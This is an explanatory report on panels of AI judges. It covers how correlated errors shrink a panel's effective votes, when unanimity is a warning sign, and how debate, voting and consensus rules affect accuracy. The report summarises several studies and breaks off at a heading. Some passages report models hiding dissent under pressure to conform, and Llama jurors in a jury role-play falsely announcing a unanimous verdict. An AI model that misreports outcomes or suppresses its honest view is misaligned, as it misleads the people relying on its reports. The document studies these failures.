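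Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Comparing different pairs of models is more informative. Other things equal, two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more on HuggingFace. Accuracy mattered more. On Helm, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than two average ones. Some pairs may also share an undisclosed lineage. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

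### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers measure error correlation by marking each judge right or wrong on every item and correlating the lists. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if one judge's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items. Two judges who are each wrong 30 per cent of the time are both wrong on 9 per cent of items if ρ is 0, and on 17 per cent if it is 0.39.

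The effective number of votes expresses this as a panel size. If one vote has variance σ², the average of *n* independent votes has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*. A panel of independent judges would have the same variance if its size were

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted their most common answer as right. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

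9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18 votes.

More judges would hardly help. At that correlation, five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes, and a panel of any size provides less than 1/0.391, or 2.56. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same kind of data and got only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes.

The majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. In Kohli's simulation, the majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error patterns was right about 94 per cent of the time. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although identifying that judge requires some known answers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

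Some of these shared errors may not be errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but on 22 of them fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the "right" label. The models may have read ambiguous sentences the same way. Ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, though, because the correlation was 0.44 on RewardBench, a test with fixed answers in which judges choose the better of two responses.

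Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks. This estimate is probably too high, because the simulation draws each label independently from the pooled human answers and so leaves out any habits that particular people share.

#### Stronger judges share more of their errors

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a higher correlation among much newer models. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs of responses from a later version of RewardBench. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64 per cent of the time, almost eight times the rate for independent judges. Their average correlation was 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.41 independent votes. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.18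 on the same pairs, and were right much less often.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation between models' errors. Suppose 3 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong and good models otherwise err independently on 5 per cent of items. The models would be marked wrong together on nearly all the items with a wrong key, and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.33 without any shared blind spot. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels hardly change the correlation among their weaker judges, but a few wrong labels affect it far more among models that make few real mistakes.

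They also tested whether training on human preferences makes judges more alike. After they trained three small models this way, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training was brief and used only one method, so the result doesn't rule out preference training as a cause of shared errors in the largest models.

### When unanimity is a warning

A toy model with invented numbers shows how a shared blind spot can make a unanimous vote less reliable. On 5 per cent of items, the blind spot leads all the judges to the same wrong answer. On the rest, each judge is independently right 80 per cent of the time.

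A panel of seven is then unanimous and right with probability 0.95 × 0.8⁷, or 19.9 per cent, and unanimous and wrong with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁷, or 5.0 per cent. About 20 per cent of its unanimous verdicts are wrong. For a panel of fifteen, the chance of a correct unanimous verdict falls to 3.3 per cent but the chance of a wrong one stays at 5 per cent, so 60 per cent of unanimous verdicts are wrong. In a five-to-two vote, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, because a split vote can't come from the blind spot and the five are 4³ = 64 times as likely to be right as the two.

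The result depends mainly on the assumption that the blind spot misleads every judge every time, so that one dissenting vote rules it out. If each judge is instead independently wrong 90 per cent of the time on blind-spot items, the share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong falls to 11 per cent for seven judges and 24 per cent for fifteen. At 70 per cent, the share is only 2 per cent for seven judges and lower still for fifteen. Larger unanimous panels become less trustworthy only if judges are wrong on blind-spot items more often than they are right on ordinary ones.

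The error correlation in the original toy model is only one sixth, so its seven judges are worth 3.5 independent votes, more than Kohli's nine judges are. Yet its unanimous verdicts are wrong about twice as often as those of Kohli's judges. The reliability of a unanimous verdict depends on whether the judges' shared mistakes are concentrated on a few items that they all get wrong, and the average correlation doesn't show this.

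#### Witnesses, judges and captured courts

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, made the same argument about police identity parades. In their example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. But in the 1 per cent of parades that are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, 90 per cent of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to 94 per cent. Further unanimous witnesses lower it, to about 59 per cent with ten, because a biased parade becomes a more likely explanation.

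Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Sanhedrin's rule against unanimous convictions. That court usually tried capital cases with 23 judges, and on similar assumptions a unanimous conviction by that many is little more reliable than a coin toss. They admit that judges who talk to each other don't vote independently, so the exact figures mean little. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule. The court must put off sentencing until the next day "in hope of finding new points in favour of the defence", and presumably no judge would look for them if all had voted to convict.

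Torun Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits*, which defends the rule as protection against captured courts, also works out how much a unanimous conviction proves. In the model, a free judge votes correctly with probability *p*. With probability λ, someone has captured the whole bench and every judge votes to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. A unanimous conviction by *n* judges is then more likely for a guilty defendant than for an innocent one by a factor of

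[(1 − λ)*p*ⁿ + λ] / [(1 − λ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ + λ]

A single dissent rules out capture, so the factor is [*p*/(1 − *p*)]ⁿ⁻². For seven judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time, a six-to-one conviction has a factor of 1,024. A unanimous conviction has a factor of 16,384 if nobody can capture the court, but only about 5 if the risk of capture is 5 per cent. The six-to-one vote is stronger evidence than the unanimous one once that risk exceeds about one in 5,200.

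A captured court convicts the guilty and the innocent alike, so it is sometimes right, unlike the blind spot in the toy model. A bias that AI judges share can work the same way. On RewardBench, all nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards whichever response had the label A, even though the prompt warned them against it. If such a bias is strong, unanimity for A proves little, while unanimity for B is better evidence than usual. Similarly, Dewan's suspicion applies only to convictions.

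The Sanhedrin's rule makes more sense as a defense against bribery than against accidental bias. Because a unanimous conviction leads to acquittal, there is little point in forcing one, and Dewan argues that faking a convincing dissent would usually cost too much. When AI models share a mistake by accident, there is no scheme to deter, so rejecting their unanimous verdicts makes sense only if those verdicts are less accurate than divided ones.

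### How often unanimous panels are right

In recent tests of blind voting, unanimous verdicts were more accurate than divided ones. The difference was clearest in Kohli's results for the main sentence task. The table leaves out 111 items on which the judges split three ways.

| Vote of the nine judges | Items | Majority right | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | 100% |
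| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

The toy model is wrong here because it treats every ordinary item as equally hard, so its judges seldom all get one right. Many real items are easy. If Kohli's judges had erred independently at their measured rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 of the 1,000 items, but they were all right on 290. When judges tend to err on the same items, their correct answers also tend to coincide, so correct unanimous verdicts are much more common than the toy model suggests.

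Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, found a similar pattern when seven models judged 3,241 programs. The majority was right on 62 per cent of four-to-three votes and 86 per cent of votes where at least five models agreed. But these larger majorities were so common that they still accounted for 370 of the panel's 569 errors.

Those wide margins were also much less reliable on faulty programs. With at least five votes on one side, the panel wrongly rejected only 7.5 per cent of working programs but approved 39 per cent of faulty ones. About 80 per cent of the programs worked, so roughly nine in ten of these approvals were right. If half the programs with a clear vote had been faulty and the error rates had stayed the same, only about 70 per cent of the approvals would have been right. A panel's approvals may therefore be much less reliable when more of the work it judges is bad.

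#### Solving a problem or judging an answer

The best case for trusting agreement comes from Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*. Liu had four models from different companies solve each problem separately instead of judging another's answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, all four agreed on 85 per cent of the problems and were right on 99.5 per cent of those. When the models wrote programs that all behaved identically, the programs passed further tests 95 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent when their behaviour differed.

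Unanimity was less reliable on two multiple-choice tests. Unanimous answers were right 77 per cent of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. These figures were still well above the panel's overall accuracy of 37 and 46 per cent, respectively. Some unanimous errors on GPQA came from a shared habit, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question needed another.

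Liu's mathematical model helps explain the difference. The chance that *M* models all give the same wrong answer is *s*ᴹ times the chance that all of them are wrong, where *s* is the chance that a model that errs picks the most tempting wrong answer. If four models are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.47, all four are wrong on 11 per cent of questions, compared with 0.8 per cent if their errors were independent. When models that err pick the tempting answer only half the time, all four rarely agree on it, and a unanimous answer is right 98.5 per cent of the time. When there are only two possible answers, as for a panel of judges that can say only "correct" or "incorrect", all the models that err give the same answer, and a unanimous answer is right only 81 per cent of the time.

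Agreement among models can also be high when their accuracy is low. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models tried to predict the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on real users. Predictions from different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the actual results. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed pupils' difficulties in maths tutoring sessions. They agreed with one another more than two human raters initially did, and more than any of them agreed with the final human verdicts.

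All these models answered without seeing one another's verdicts. Agreement after a discussion deserves less weight because models may copy each other. Shu found that one round of debate made most panels unanimous but hardly improved their accuracy.

### Does mixing model families help?

Using models from different families usually lowers error correlation, but often only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge set-ups to check product data for online shops, reports one of the larger reductions. The last two columns of the table apply the formula for effective votes to a panel of seven.

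| | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families | Effective votes, one family | Effective votes, mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Liu | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, strongest judges | 0.40 | 0.42 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Kohli's figure for a single family comes from only two pairs of models, so the difference is uncertain. But in each of the panel's three most strongly correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 votes, slightly less than the average for panels of seven drawn from the nine judges.

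Asking one model several times is usually worse than asking several different models. Liu found a correlation of 0.68 among repeated answers from the same model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries of only Qwen3 models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so seven votes were worth barely more than one. Mixing model families under a shared prompt still didn't make the errors independent.

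Mixing strong and weak judges lowered the correlation much more in Hossain and colleagues' tests. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07 on RewardBench. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective votes, from 1.88 to 3.83, and raised its accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. A panel of only the three leading models from different companies did better, at 93.3 per cent. On a second dataset, which tested the safety of responses, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0 for those three. Weak judges make different mistakes partly because they make more of them, so adding them doesn't always make a panel more accurate than a few strong judges.

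Replacing one or two judges may be a better compromise. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two that duplicated the others. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, yet the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and their diversity, measured separately, rose by 25 to 56 per cent. Li and colleagues needed known answers to find these swaps, so anyone copying the method would first need to test the candidate judges on items with a trustworthy answer key.

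## Do AI panels decide better when they must agree?

AI panels probably don't decide better when they must agree, at least on questions with a right answer. In the most direct test, panels of three models scored about the same whether two members or all three had to agree. A unanimity rule makes juries deliberate for longer, but AI models usually agree so quickly that the rule seldom prolongs their discussion. Most other experiments impose no such rule and compare debate with a simple vote. In these experiments, debate adds little accuracy on average, but it makes panels far more likely to be unanimous, including on wrong answers.

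### Seven decision rules compared

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested seven decision rules while keeping the rest of the set-up as constant as they could. Each panel consisted of three copies of the same Llama 3 model, each playing a different expert. The panels answered questions from six datasets, three that mainly test knowledge and three that mainly test reasoning.

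Under the three consensus rules, one member proposes an answer and each later speaker either agrees with the previous message or offers an alternative. The discussion ends once more than 50 per cent, more than 66 per cent, or all of the members agree, depending on the rule. Under the four voting rules, members talk for three turns, write down a solution each, and then vote by casting one vote each, ranking the solutions, dividing points among them, or approving as many as they like. Approval voting left 59 per cent of the panels on one dataset without a decision because the models approved nearly everything, so Kaesberg and colleagues excluded it from their averages.

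With the smaller of two Llama models, voting scored 13.2 percentage points higher on the reasoning datasets, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on the knowledge datasets. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend voting for reasoning and consensus for knowledge. The individual results support this much less clearly. (The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD 2.0, where the score measures overlap with the reference answer.)

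| Dataset | Small model: voting | Small model: majority consensus | Small model: unanimity | Large model: voting | Large model: majority consensus | Large model: unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 53.2 | 54.2 | 73.8 | 74.0 | 72.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 54.6 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7 | 32.3 | 30.0 | 44.6 | 43.7 | 45.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.1 | 43.4 | 69.9 | 58.2 | 56.7 |
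| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 58.6 | 59.9 | 58.8 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 78.1 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 59.6 | 61.3 | 61.3 |

Two datasets account for nearly all of the reasoning gap. The larger gap is on MuSR, but Kaesberg and colleagues explain that the small model failed to follow the prompt there under the consensus rules. With the large model, which did follow the prompt, consensus did slightly better than voting. The MuSR result is therefore not evidence that requiring agreement harms reasoning.

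The gap on SQuAD 2.0 is better supported, because it is just as wide with the large model. This dataset contains questions about passages, some of which can't be answered from the passage. Voting did better on the answerable questions and consensus did better on the unanswerable ones, where stricter consensus rules did better than looser ones. Kaesberg and colleagues think that repeated checks help members catch small errors. Another possibility is that panels that must agree settle on "unknown" more often, which would help when there is no answer and hurt when there is one. A stricter jury rule involves a similar trade-off, since it makes both right and wrong convictions rarer.

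The advantage of consensus on knowledge questions shrank to 0.7 points with the large model. A single copy of that model, told to reason step by step, beat every consensus panel on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MuSR.

#### Two of three or all three

Comparing majority consensus with unanimity is more informative about the effect of requiring everyone to agree. Averaged over the six datasets, the small model scored 42.1 under majority consensus and 41.8 under unanimity, and the large model scored 62.4 and 61.8, respectively.

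These differences are well within the range of random variation. In a panel of three, "more than 50 per cent" and "more than 66 per cent" both mean at least two members, so the majority and supermajority rules are the same. Yet their scores differed by 3.5 points on StrategyQA with the small model and by 3.9 points on SQuAD 2.0 with the large one.

The unanimity rule also had few chances to affect the score. On MMLU, 80 per cent of panels had a majority in the first turn, and 59.5 per cent were already unanimous. Requiring the third member's agreement therefore prolonged the discussion on only about a fifth of the questions. If the extra discussion had corrected one in ten of those, the score would have risen by about two points, which this experiment could easily have failed to detect. The result is therefore fair evidence only against a large benefit from unanimity.

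Consensus panels needed 1.42 rounds on average and voting panels 3.38, partly because members could not vote before the third round. The extra rounds may have made the voting panels less accurate. In a separate test on StrategyQA, Kaesberg and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly as members talked for more rounds before voting, and rose slightly as the panel grew.

In these panels, one member drafted an answer without a blind vote first, and the others mostly endorsed or polished it. When every member had to write a draft first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 points. It rose by 7.4 points when members of voting panels worked separately and saw only one another's previous solutions. Both changes helped more than any change in how many members had to agree.

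*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a longer account of the experiments, adds a rule under which one model acts as a judge and picks the answer. Like voting, this rule worked best on logic problems. All of these results come from models that Meta released in 2024 and may not hold for current models, which follow instructions much more reliably.

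### Does debate beat a simple vote?

A rule that forced panel members to keep talking could be worthwhile if discussion improved their answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether it does by comparing the majority of five blind votes with the majority after two, three or five rounds of debate. They used seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to medicine, and varied who could see whose answers.

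| | One model alone | Majority of five blind votes | Best form of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, average accuracy | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Debate beat a single model, but voting without debate usually did better than both. On common-sense questions, however, some forms of debate with Qwen scored 2.7 points higher than the vote, and debate was slightly ahead on medical questions when panel members played professionals such as a doctor and a psychologist. In a smaller test with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, debate and voting scored about the same.

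#### Why beliefs may not improve

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model of how members update their beliefs. Each member starts with some weight on every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the member adds one unit of weight to each answer for every panel member, including itself, that gave that answer.

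Suppose a member's total weight is *A*, the right answer's share is *p*, and the member sees *m* answers. If the members it sees are on average just as likely to be right, it can expect *mp* of those answers to be right. The expected share of the right answer after the update is then

(*Ap* + *mp*) / (*A* + *m*) = *p*,

which is exactly where it started. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Any particular debate may move a member towards the truth or away from it, but the movements cancel out on average.

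For example, five members might each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that each has a 6/10 chance of answering correctly. If four of the five answer correctly, everyone's belief in the right answer rises to 7/10. If only one does, it falls to 4/10. Averaged over all possible results, it stays at 6/10.

Debate leaves the average member just as accurate, but the panel's vote can still get worse. All the members have updated on the same lucky or unlucky set of answers, so their errors are more correlated. In this example, the majority is right 68.3 per cent of the time in the blind vote and 66.7 per cent after one round of debate.

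The model's weak point is its assumption that members only count answers. A member gives a flawless proof the same weight as a guess, so the model excludes persuasion by good argument from the start and can't show that real debates are useless. That evidence has to come from the experiments, and in most of them the five members' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round.

Qwen's arithmetic results are harder to reconcile with the theory. The panel's blind vote was right 99 per cent of the time, but after five rounds in which members saw one another's answers, the panel was right only 67 per cent of the time. A single copy was right 81 per cent of the time, so discussion seems to have made the individual members less accurate.

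Estornell and Liu (2024) had already argued on theoretical grounds that debates between similar models tend to converge on the majority's answer, even when it is a common misconception. In Choi and colleagues' model, debate does not push answers towards the majority on average. But under both theories, more rounds won't reliably lead a panel to adopt a correct minority's answer.

Choi and colleagues also tried to steer the debate towards correct answers. When they used the answer key to stop members from abandoning a right answer, average accuracy with Qwen rose to between 82 and 84 per cent, well above the blind vote. Someone on the panel therefore often had the right answer when the majority did not. Their best methods without an answer key were to have members keep an answer that matched the majority, or adopt the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate,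 but neither beat the blind vote on average.

#### Newer and less direct tests

More recent evidence also suggests that the benefit is small. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of panels of Qwen models from 88.0 to 89.2 per cent. But when most members began with a wrong answer, 76 per cent of the panels ended up unanimous on that answer. When the members reconsidered without communicating, only 54 per cent of Qwen panels and 43 per cent of Llama panels did so. A unanimity rule would have let most of those errors through, because all the members had come to agree on the wrong answer.

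Kaushal and Singh (2026) report a much larger failure of deliberation in *DeliberationBench*. Five small models each drafted answers to 270 questions. When GPT-4o simply picked the best draft, its choice won 82.5 per cent of the comparisons, while the best of three "deliberation" procedures won 13.8 per cent.

This result is much weaker than it looks because GPT-4o both chose the winning method's answers and graded the comparison, so it was often judging its own choice. A second grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with its verdicts only 68 per cent of the time. None of the three procedures required agreement. In two of them, a smaller model ranked or scored the drafts without any discussion. In the third, models defended the drafts before a judge, which resembles a trial more than jury deliberation. At most, the study shows that elaborate ways of choosing among drafts can be worse than asking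 a strong model to compare them directly.

### When discussion can rescue a wrong majority

Discussion can help more when members know different things. Choi and colleagues gave all their models the same question and no private evidence, so a member could learn only from the others' reasoning. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, mostly used tasks in which each member holds a few clues and the panel must combine them to find the right answer, so a blind vote does badly by design.

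Their mathematical model explains when a small correct minority will grow. Suppose nearly everyone on a panel believes the wrong answer. A member who knows better hides its dissent and states the majority's answer with probability *c*. Having done so, it comes to accept that answer with probability *a*. If it speaks up instead, its dissent makes others reconsider, which wins over new members at a net rate *γ*. After one round, the size of the correct minority is multiplied by about

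1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The minority grows if this number is above 1, which means that *c* must be below a critical rate of

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the critical rate is 0.55, so the minority can win over the panel only if its members speak up at least 45 per cent of the time. If members who reconsider are no more likely to end up right than wrong, *γ* is zero and speaking up doesn't help. Choi and colleagues similarly assume that updates don't move members towards the truth on average. The two models are compatible because they describe panels that differ in how well their members recognize a better answer.

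Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models by asking each panel member for a private answer as well as a public one. As predicted, the further a panel's rate of hidden dissent was above the critical rate, the less the panel gained from discussion. When the researchers made members always state the majority's answer, the gain nearly disappeared. Forbidding members to do so helped only one of the four models in that test, because the other three already gave the same answer in private and in public.

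They also varied the instructions. Members told to value cohesion hid their dissent more often than members told to answer honestly, and their panels failed more often. A unanimity rule might well have the same effect as the cohesion instruction if the prompt mentions it, but this experiment had no such rule. Its members also exchanged only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so they had little chance to persuade each other with a good argument.

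### What panels lose on the way to agreement

When a question has no established right answer, people might value discussion because it brings together more of the relevant considerations. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tested whether AI panels keep those considerations in view. They collected 710 moral dilemmas that had divided human readers, such as whether someone had treated a relative unfairly, and 1,044 disputed issues from the news. GPT-5 split the background of each case into short facts and marked those that could change a reader's judgement. Each panel member received some of the facts and an initial position, and the panel then discussed the case for three rounds.

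As the members' positions converged, facts disappeared from their messages, even though the prompts had told them to keep their facts as far as possible. By the third round, between 22 and 72 per cent of the critical facts no longer appeared in any member's message, depending on the model, the subject and who could see whose messages. Specific details tended to disappear first, while general statements survived. When GPT-5 tried to reconstruct the news issues from what was left after three rounds, it judged 58 per cent of the reconstructions misleading.

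Discussion seems to cause much of the loss. On the news issues, panels of GPT-4.1 lost 68 per cent of the critical facts when members talked to one another, but only 19 per cent when each member rewrote its view three times alone. The limit of one paragraph per message probably contributed, because members who had to respond to several others had less room for their own facts. A fact also counted as lost if members had mentioned it earlier but left it out of their last message. Jurors who stop repeating a piece of testimony have not necessarily forgotten it, so the figures are weak evidence about human juries. The models were more likely to lose the omitted facts, because their prompts contained only the latest messages, but a designer could reduce this loss by giving every member the full record.

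Wan and colleagues also tested whether the loss affects decisions. They chose moral cases that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts, and found that panels got 19 per cent of them wrong. Some decline was inevitable, because the cases were selected so that the single model scored 100 per cent, and no panel member started with all the facts. But the result shows that a panel's members can have all the necessary facts between them and still fail to use them.

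A unanimity rule would not obviously make panels lose fewer or more facts. When Wan and colleagues told members to be stubborn, the panels kept a wider range of positions but lost about as many facts. So a hung panel isn't necessarily better informed than one that agrees.

### People and models solve the same puzzle

Two studies from 2026 compare AI panels with human groups directly. Both use DeliData, a collection of 500 online chats in which small groups of people tried to solve a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. Players see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and pick the ones they need to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The right choice is every vowel and every odd number, but most people overlook the odd number and pick the even one.

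In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 of these chats with models in place of the people. Each model started from the answer one participant gave before the discussion, so the AI panels began with the same disagreements as the human groups. The models were two versions of DeepSeek, one that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't.

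About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, which makes full agreement harder to measure. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone posted, 51 per cent ended in full agreement. The corresponding AI panels reached full agreement 85 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 96 per cent with it.

The extra agreement was often on the right answer. Of the 100 human groups, only 11 agreed on the right cards and 13 on wrong ones, while the reasoning model's panels agreed on the right cards 84 per cent of the time and on wrong ones 12 per cent. But the model may have succeeded because it was familiar with this famous puzzle. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", the reasoning panels still agreed 99 per cent of the time, and 74 per cent of all panels agreed on a wrong answer.

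In another test, Shao prevented the members from seeing one another's messages. The table shows the results for the model without extended reasoning on the original puzzle.

| | All members agree on the right cards | All members agree on wrong cards | Share of unanimous panels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members can't see one another's messages | 26% | 5% | 85% |
| Members discuss | 55% | 32% | 63% |

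Discussion doubled the number of panels that agreed on the right answer, but the number that agreed on a wrong answer rose nearly sevenfold. Unanimity therefore became a less reliable sign that the panel was right.

In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) let models form their own first answers. Each panel had three small open-weight models, which could speak, stay silent, change their answers or leave. Discussion raised the average member's score by 2 to 12 percentage points, depending on the models, compared with 12 points for people. The models followed the majority more than people did, settled on an answer sooner, and were less likely to bring up a card that only one member had chosen.

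When only one of three models began with the right answer, all three nevertheless ended with it in about 52 per cent of panels. Among human groups that began with one correct member, everyone ended with the right answer only about 32 per cent of the time. The human figure probably understates how often people were persuaded, because a group counts as a failure if even one silent participant never updates an answer. It also comes from only 96 groups.

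The models were less good at keeping correct answers. In 35 per cent of panels where all three began with the right answer, at least one ended with a wrong one. Stronger models may not have this problem. In one test with GPT-5, the panels' final accuracy was 98 per cent, which left too few mistakes to study.

Neither experiment is strong evidence about juries, because the participants were strangers chatting about a puzzle with a provable answer, and nobody required them to agree. But the experiments do show that an AI panel is a poor substitute for a human group. Using panels like Shao's to predict how often real juries would hang would probably give a figure that is far too low.

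### Twelve Angry Men with AI jurors

One experiment imposed a unanimity rule, and its panels almost never agreed. In the film *12 Angry Men* (1957), a jury starts 11–1 in favour of convicting a teenager of murdering his father, and the lone holdout persuades the others to acquit. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) gave twelve copies of a model the film's characters and evidence and told them their verdict had to be unanimous. Of 18 juries, 17 hung and one acquitted.

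Half the juries used GPT-4o and half used Llama 4 Scout, with three runs for each of three versions of the instructions.

| Instructions | Average vote changes per run, GPT-4o | Average vote changes per run, Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors start with their votes from the film | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| The same, but with an instruction to keep an open mind | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Jurors choose their own first vote | 0.7 | 3.3 |

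The only acquittal came from Llama jurors who had chosen their own first votes. In every run, the model playing the holdout kept raising reasonable doubts, but the others rarely responded to them. Some Llama jurors announced a unanimous verdict when there was none, described themselves leaving the room and wrote "THE END".

Ersoz concludes that heavier training on human feedback makes models too rigid to deliberate. The evidence is thin because the experiment compares only two models, which differ in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published exactly how it trained GPT-4o.

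The set-up could more simply explain most of the deadlocks. The prompts described one juror as absolutely certain of the boy's guilt, another as a bigot with no interest in the evidence, and the holdout as unshakeable, so a model that changed its vote would often have been departing from its role. The discussions were also very short, lasting between 36 and 84 turns, or three to seven remarks per juror. Ersoz declared a jury hung after three ballots in a row without a change, whereas a real judge would have told the jurors to keep deliberating.

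In real juries, a lone holdout seldom persuades the other eleven, so the panels' failure to repeat the film's ending doesn't set them apart. But most real juries that start at 11–1 do reach a verdict, usually the majority's. The experiment can't show whether models are harder to persuade than jurors, because Ersoz had no human juries for comparison and the film is fiction.

The roles in the prompts probably explain much of why Shao's panels agreed nearly every time and Ersoz's almost never did. In Shao's own experiment, telling the models to stay in character reduced full agreement from 99 to 82 per cent for the version without extended reasoning. Prompt writers can therefore make an AI panel more or less likely to fail to agree without changing the evidence or the decision rule.

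## Are outnumbered AI models persuaded or only compliant?

Outnumbered AI models that join the majority are seldom persuaded by an argument, but most aren't simply complying either. Many change their answers even when they reconsider the question without peers. Most of the others follow their peers' verdicts whether or not the peers give reasons, as a person might trust a better-informed group. A few experiments find behaviour that resembles giving in to social pressure, and one finds traces of the abandoned reasoning inside models that have switched. Neither finding shows that a model privately holds a view it won't state.

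### One round of debate ends most disagreement

After their blind vote on the 600 programs, Shu's seven judges debated for three rounds, seeing one another's verdicts with up to 400 characters of reasons for each. The verdicts were unsigned and in random order, so no judge could favour a peer it recognised. The table covers the 291 programs for which all seven judges gave a readable verdict in every round.

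| | Unanimous | Four-to-three splits | Verdicts changed since the last round | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| First debate round | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| Second debate round | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| Third debate round | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

Nearly all the new agreement appeared in the first round, and it hardly made the panel more accurate. The debate corrected two of the majority's 24 errors and added none. The judges were unanimous on only 8 of those 24 errors in the blind vote, but by the third round they were unanimous on all 22 that remained. Repeating the first round twice gave almost the same increase in agreement. On 141 competition maths problems, one round raised unanimity from 73.8 to 97.2 per cent and the number of unanimous errors from one to seven.

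In the first round, 96.3 per cent of flips went to the side that most of the judge's peers had taken, excluding six cases in which the judge saw a tie. Shu calls this the absorption of dissenters rather than error correction, but most of the dissenters had been wrong. The blind majority was right on 160 of the 176 programs that split the panel. On each of the other 16, at most three judges dissented, so at most 48 of the roughly 240 flips can have gone from a right answer to a wrong one held by the majority. The panel's vote barely improved because most of the judges that corrected themselves had already been outvoted.

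### Had dissent marked the errors?

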